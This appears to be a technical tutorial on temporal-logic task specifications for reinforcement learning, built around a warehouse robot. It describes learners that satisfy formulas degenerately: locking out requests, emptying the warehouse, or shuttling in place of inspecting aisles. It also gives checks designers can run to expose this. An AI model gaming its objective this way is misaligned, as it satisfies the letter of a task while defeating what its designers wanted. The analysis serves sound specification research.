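A formula's form doesn't determine whether its indifference is a safeguard or a loophole. "If there is a fire, put it out" becomes G(fire → F out), and "if a request comes, answer it" becomes G(request → F answer). A robot can satisfy either formula by making sure that the condition never arises. This is the best way to comply with the first instruction but the worst way to comply with the second, because a robot that locks the service door to prevent requests isn't doing its job.

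| Behaviour | Satisfies the formula | If the condition is a fire | If the condition is a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents the condition | Yes | Best | Worst way to comply |
| Waits for the condition and responds | Yes | Good | Best |
| Brings about the condition and responds | Yes | Worst way to comply | Usually harmless |
| Waits for the condition and does not respond | No | Failure | Failure |

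Responding to the condition ties with preventing it only if every response succeeds. Suppose the robot serves for ten years, the condition arises once a year, and each response succeeds with probability 0.99. A robot that waits and responds satisfies the formula with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, while one that prevents the condition satisfies it with probability 1. If the condition is a fire caused by charging at high power, the maximizer charges slowly, which is what the designer would want. But if the condition is a request, the maximizer locks the door so that nobody can make one.

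Prevention can also go too far with fires. Suppose lightning causes one fire a year, and the number of fires falls in proportion to the amount of stock in the warehouse. Removing half the stock raises the probability of satisfying the task from 0.90 to about 0.95, and removing all of it raises the probability to 1. A maximizer would therefore empty the building. Over an endless run, a warehouse with any stock would eventually have a fire that the robot fails to put out, so emptying it would have probability 1 and any other choice probability 0.

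Bloem and colleagues describe published versions of the request problem and compare the problem to a coach who promises to win a match if no player gets injured, and who can keep the promise by injuring a player. Their formal example assumes that the environment sends infinitely many requests but never repeats a request before it gets a grant. The system must grant each request at the next step. If the system never gives a grant, the environment must violate the assumption, either by sending a second request or by sending no more. The system therefore satisfies its specification by doing nothing.

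One branch of synthesis often uses a stricter reading of "if the assumption holds, the guarantee holds", in which the system loses if it breaks a safety guarantee before the environment breaks a safety assumption. This rules out the trick when a grant is due at the next step, but not when it is only due eventually, because then there is no step at which the system has definitely broken its guarantee.

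Bloem and colleagues also suggest payoffs for a system that should cooperate with its environment: 1 if both the assumption and the guarantee hold, 0.75 if only the guarantee holds, 0.25 if only the assumption holds, and 0 if neither does. If we treat the arrival of a request as the assumption and the answer as the guarantee, a request with an answer scores highest, which is right for a service desk. For fires, the same payoffs would rank a fire that the robot puts out above no fire at all. Almagor and Kupferman's clause, which lowers the value of a run without requests, would likewise reward a robot for lighting a fire and putting it out.

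Vacuity checks also treat the two cases alike. Locking the door and preventing every fire both mean that the formula never requires b, so both get a vacuity score of 1. Bacchiani deliberately does not order his categories from good to bad. A reviewer has to know whether the designer would welcome the absence of the condition, and G(a → F b) does not contain that information.

### When each side is right

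Indifference protects against excess when the learner can satisfy the task with probability 1 by ordinary means, or when a threshold lets it stop short of the maximum probability, because it then gains nothing from extra resources or extreme measures. This protection is useful only if someone has also chosen a sensible way to select among the satisfying policies, such as an explicit cost, a record of what competent people did, or the separate reward of a shielded learner. Otherwise, the designer must be willing to accept any satisfying policy, including the least demanding one.

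Indifference is a loophole when the satisfying policies differ in ways that matter to the designer, the tie-breaker favours little effort, and the evaluation reports only satisfaction. In the warehouse, the robot has no reason to lock out staff or acquire more panels, but it also has no reason to enter an aisle. With a conditional formula, whether indifference is a safeguard or a loophole depends on whether the designer wants the condition to occur. A policy that prevents fires can be a success, while one that prevents requests is a failure, even if both satisfy their formulas with probability 1.

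When no policy can reach probability 1 but some do better than others, the objective is not indifferent between them. It ranks the smallest gain in reliability above any saving in resources, so the designer has to worry about excess instead of minimal effort. When every policy has probability 0, all behaviours tie, including harmful ones, so the objective neither protects the designer nor guides the learner.

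## Stating which satisfying behaviour is wanted

A designer who cares which satisfying behaviour a learner adopts has to supply more than a formula that the behaviour satisfies. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, define three kinds of task that could carry this extra information:

- A set of acceptable policies. In the warehouse, this could be the tours in both directions and nothing else.
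- An ordering of policies. The designer could rank the tour above stepping into a1 and straight back, that above the shuttle, and the shuttle above a robot that never returns to the panel. Some pairs may stay unranked.
- An ordering of runs of a fixed length. The designer could rank 100-step runs by the number of aisles the robot inspects.

They then ask which of these tasks a Markov reward can express. Such a reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. They consider deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if they all earn the same discounted return from the start state and every other policy earns less. It expresses an ordering if the returns follow that order.

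### What a reward can express

Abel and colleagues prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. One such task requires a robot on a grid to always move in the same direction, whichever direction it chooses.

The warehouse contains such a task too. Suppose the designer accepts only the two tours, and some Markov reward makes both optimal. Together, the tours use both moves along the ring in each of its ten cells, so all of these moves must be optimal. With discounting, any policy that makes only optimal moves is optimal, so a robot that paces between a4 and a5 forever would also be optimal, although it never returns to the panel.

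The paper also considers a weaker requirement, under which acceptable policies may have different returns as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable one. This doesn't help in the warehouse. If one of the tours is not optimal, changing one of its moves can raise its return, and the changed policy is no longer a tour. A reward can still express the clockwise tour alone, by giving 1 for every clockwise move.

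Rewards also cannot express some orderings of runs, for a similar reason. Suppose a robot chooses left or right twice, in a room where its choices change nothing, and the designer prefers one move of each kind to two of the same kind. Whatever reward each move gets, the discounted returns of left-right and right-left have the same sum as those of left-left and right-right, so the two mixed runs cannot both have higher returns than the two repetitive ones.

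For a known, finite environment, Abel and colleagues give polynomial-time algorithms that either construct a suitable reward or report that none exists. Given a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm solves a linear program for a reward that ranks them above every unacceptable policy that differs from one of them in exactly one state. They also tested random sets of policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share of sets with one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

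There are also tasks that provably have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

Designers can get around these limits by enlarging the state or using more than one reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes the restriction as applying to rewards that are Markov in the same state space, so it doesn't apply to a reward that also depends on memory. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several Markov rewards together can characterize any set of deterministic policies.

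### What a formula can express

A formula expresses a set of acceptable policies, its optimal set, which may be one that no Markov reward can express. If the middle aisle cell, a5, again has the label "far", then among deterministic policies that depend only on the current cell, GF check ∧ GF far accepts exactly the two tours. A deterministic policy of this kind makes the same move every time it is in a4, so it cannot go through a4 to a5 and return the same way.

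A formula can only divide runs into those that satisfy it and those that don't, so it cannot put three runs in a strict order. The same limit applies to deterministic policies in an environment without randomness, because each produces a single run. No formula can, for instance, rank the tour above the shuttle and the shuttle above a stranded robot. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating objectives and proves that LTL and Markov rewards can each express policy orderings that the other cannot.

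### Three repairs of the warehouse task

The designer could repair GF check by strengthening the formula, adding a second objective or grading satisfaction. Each repair excludes the shuttle but can create new ties.

Strengthening the formula to GF check ∧ GF far forces the robot to keep visiting the middle of the ring. Once the robot can use the automaton state as memory, it can walk from the panel through a1–a4 to a5 and back the same way. This takes 10 steps, the same as the tour, but the robot never enters a6–a9.

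A discounted reward for progress on the formula cannot distinguish the two walks, and neither can any other score that depends only on the labels. Both walks reach a5 at step 5 and the panel at step 10, and neither passes a labelled cell in between, so they produce the same sequence of labels. Satisfaction probability alone also allows the robot to shuttle and visit a5 less and less often.

The designer could instead label every aisle cell and require GF a1 through GF a9. The tour is then the quickest way to cover all nine cells and return, since walking out and back on both sides takes 18 steps rather than 10. Discounting at every step therefore favours the tour, but maximizing satisfaction probability alone still allows the robot to tour only once a year. An automaton that checks off the labels in a fixed order also introduces a bias towards one direction. If the order is check, a1, a2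 and so on, the clockwise tour completes it every 10 steps and the anticlockwise tour only every 90.

A second objective can give a reward of 1 for each aisle the robot enters for the first time since its last visit to the panel, which is the reward used earlier to select the tour. This reward is not Markov on cells, because it depends on which aisles the robot has already entered since that visit. Tracking them takes little extra memory, since only 18 sets of aisles can occur between two visits.

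The designer should rank this objective below satisfaction. Suppose a door next to the panel leads to an annex with 50 new aisles in a row and no way back. With a discount factor of 0.9, entering the annex earns 9.95 and touring forever earns 9.41, so a learner that maximized only the inspection reward would enter the annex and never return to the panel. Ranking satisfaction above the inspection reward keeps the robot out of the annex.

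The only behaviours that then tie are the two directions of the tour and mixtures of them, which is harmless. Other versions of the reward allow worse ties again. If each aisle gives reward only once per run, the robot can tour once and then shuttle forever without losing reward. If the designer compares long-run averages, a robot that shuttles for its first year does as well as one that tours from the start.

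A strict ranking still selects the shuttle if the tour fails even slightly more often. The designer could instead consider only policies that satisfy the formula with probability at least 0.99 and choose the one that inspects the most aisles. Subramani and colleagues prove that no objective that averages a score over runs can express indifference above such a threshold. They also show that some lexicographic orderings, in which one aim always takes priority over another, cannot be represented by assigning each policy a single number.

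A graded formula separates the tour from the out-and-back walk only if the grade counts aisles, not time. With a label for each aisle cell, the designer can write

GF check ∧ G(check → X A),

where A is the average of the nine values of (¬check U a_i). Each of these values is 1 if the robot enters aisle cell a_i before it next reaches the panel, and 0 otherwise. The formula's value is therefore the share of aisles that the robot inspects in its worst round, provided it keeps returning.

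| Policy | Aisles inspected per 100 steps | Satisfies GF check ∧ GF far | Graded value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tour | 90 | Yes | 1 |
| Out to a5 and back | 50 | Yes | 5/9 |
| Tour with ever longer pacing between a1 and a2 | 0 (in the limit) | Yes | 1 |
| Shuttle with ever rarer tours | 0 (in the limit) | Yes | 0 |
| Shuttle | 0 | No | 0 |

The graded formula gives the full score to a robot that inspects every aisle, even if it takes longer over each round. Since the score depends only on the worst round, the robot also has no incentive to do better after a bad one. If a fallen box once limits it to six aisles, it can turn back at a6 in every later round without lowering its score.

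### How far strengthening can go

Adding clauses until only the tour satisfies the formula can leave all policies tied at probability 0 when something blocks the robot. For example, a formula could require a1 one step after each visit to the panel, a2 two steps after it, and so on around the ring. In the original warehouse, only the clockwise tour satisfies this formula. If a box blocks the robot in one round in 1,000, the probability of completing 1,000 rounds without interruption is about 0.37, and over an endless run it is 0. All policies then tie, as they did in the warehouse with jams. They also tie at 0 if GF a7 is one of the clauses and a wall permanently closes off a7.

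Deadlines have a similar weakness. Bloem and colleagues argue that a fixed limit on the wait for a grant is not robust, because the right limit depends on the number of clients and the length of a step. In the warehouse, a rule that the robot must return within 10 steps permits the tour, but adding one aisle cell would make every full round too long.

Each new clause also has its own least demanding behaviour. If the designer adds G(gap_seen → F gap_reported) to make the robot report gaps on the shelves, the robot can satisfy it by driving past the shelves with its camera off. Labelling the cells where the camera is on and requiring the robot to visit them would rule this out, but the robot could then film the floor.

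### Learning the preference from people

Designers and users may recognize a good run more easily than they can describe it in logic, so several recent methods ask them to judge or compare runs.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a learner that infers a formula from a user's yes-or-no answers. The learner keeps a hypothesis, looks for a rival formula that fits all the answers so far, and asks about a run on which the two disagree. In one example, the hypothesis requires a delivery at some step after every pickup, so it accepts a run with two pickups followed by one delivery, which the user rejects. If no run distinguishes the two formulas, the learner drops the rival without asking. The designer can limit the questions to runs that are possible in the environment.

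With this method, the learner can ask only about differences that appear in the labels. If the labels are "check" and "far", the learner cannot distinguish the tour from the out-and-back walk, so no question can reveal that the user prefers the tour. The method also produces a formula, which cannot rank the runs it accepts.

Rahmani and Fu (2025), in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, learn such a ranking. In their example, a robot bee pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids. The user most prefers tulips first and then at least one other kind of flower, and least prefers no pollination, only daisies or only orchids. In between are two outcomes that the user considers incomparable: only tulips, or two kinds of flower starting with daisies or orchids. For each pair of finite runs, the user can answer that one is better, that they are equally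 good, or that they are not comparable. The method learns both the classes of runs and the order between them, as an automaton whose states have ranks instead of just being accepting or not.

If the comparisons cover enough cases, the algorithm provably finds the smallest automaton that represents the user's preferences. But deciding whether an automaton with at most k states fits a given set of answers is NP-complete, so finding the smallest one can be slow.

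Another approach keeps the designer's formula and learns from a user's preferences how much each part matters. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) adds positive weights to a signal temporal logic formula, which gives each run a margin that is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. The weights multiply the margins of parts of the formula or of moments in time. They can change the size of a run's score but not its sign, so no run that violates the formula can rank above one that satisfies it, whatever the user prefers.

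In their navigation test, a robot had to visit one of two regions and then a third, while avoiding an unsafe area. The researchers formed five pairs of runs and learned the weights from a preference within each pair. Reversing just one preference changed the robot's path. The method still needs an expert to write the formula.

Weighting the parts of a formula cannot always produce the wanted ranking of runs. Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*, study the formula "x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0" on four runs whose starting values of x and y are (8, 1/8), (2, 1/2), (1/2, 2) and (1/8, 8). Each run's score is the lower of its two weighted values. No choice of weights puts the first and last runs in the top two places, and only a handful of the 24 possible rankings can be produced. Writing the same formula twice, joined by "or", allows all 24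 without changing the logical meaning, but joining the two copies with "and" does not help.

In the warehouse, weights on the distances along the ring to the panel and to a5 could not separate the tour from the out-and-back walk, because at every step the robot on the tour is as far from each place as the robot on the walk.

*Logic of Fuzzy Paths* (2026) proposes a logic whose specifications are paths that can be satisfied to different degrees. A specification might give an average position at each moment and a spread around it, both of which a learner can estimate from demonstrations. Recordings of workers touring clockwise would distinguish the tour from the out-and-back walk, because the positions on the two routes differ after step 5. But if half the workers went the other way, a single average path would match neither direction, so the designer would have to treat the directions separately.

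### What to check and report

Designers can find most of these problems before deployment with a few checks:

1. List the satisfying behaviours. In a small environment, a designer can do this by hand. Otherwise, a model checker can test one suspicion at a time. To find out whether GF check ∧ GF far makes the robot enter a7, the designer adds G not-a7 and recomputes the highest satisfaction probability. It is still 1, and the policy that the tool returns is an out-and-back walk.
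2. Compare the best and worst satisfying policies on a separate measure of usefulness, such as aisles inspected per 100 steps. This also detects slow or rare tours, which the first check can miss because they enter every aisle.
3. Recompute the highest satisfaction probability after adding each clause, along with that of the intended behaviour. If the highest probability drops, the new clause conflicts with the others or with the environment. If only that of the intended behaviour drops, the clause excludes what the designer wanted.
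4. Measure how often each clause plays a role in successful runs, using a vacuity score, and then test the policy where the clause applies. Bacchiani recommends scenarios that force the triggering condition. In his FrozenLake task, for example, a designer could start the learner on the "act" cell and see whether it goes on to "reset".
5. Train with many seeds. In FrozenLake, 6 of the 50 policies trained with the sparse reward exercised the reset clause. If each run has a 12% chance of doing so, five seeds would miss this behaviour more than half the time, and a designer would need 24 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.
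6. Vary the discount factor and the way the learner discounts. If the policy changes, discounting is influencing the result. If it doesn't, discounting may still be the cause, so the designer should also try eventual discounting, which has no preference for short loops.

Differences between seeds may also mean that training was too short. In Bacchiani's Whisky-and-Gold task, the learner must reach gold without taking whisky, because whisky makes its later actions unreliable. The best policy for the task reward avoids the whisky, but only 27 of 50 runs with that reward learned to satisfy the formula with certainty. The problem disappeared with more training. Designers should check that each run has converged before they attribute the differences to tie-breaking.

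A report on the trained policy should give the satisfaction probability, the discounting scheme, any shaping or second objective, the number of seeds and the range of behaviours across those seeds. For the warehouse, a reader would learn that the robot shuttles from "satisfies GF check with probability 1, inspects no aisles, same result in 50 seeds".
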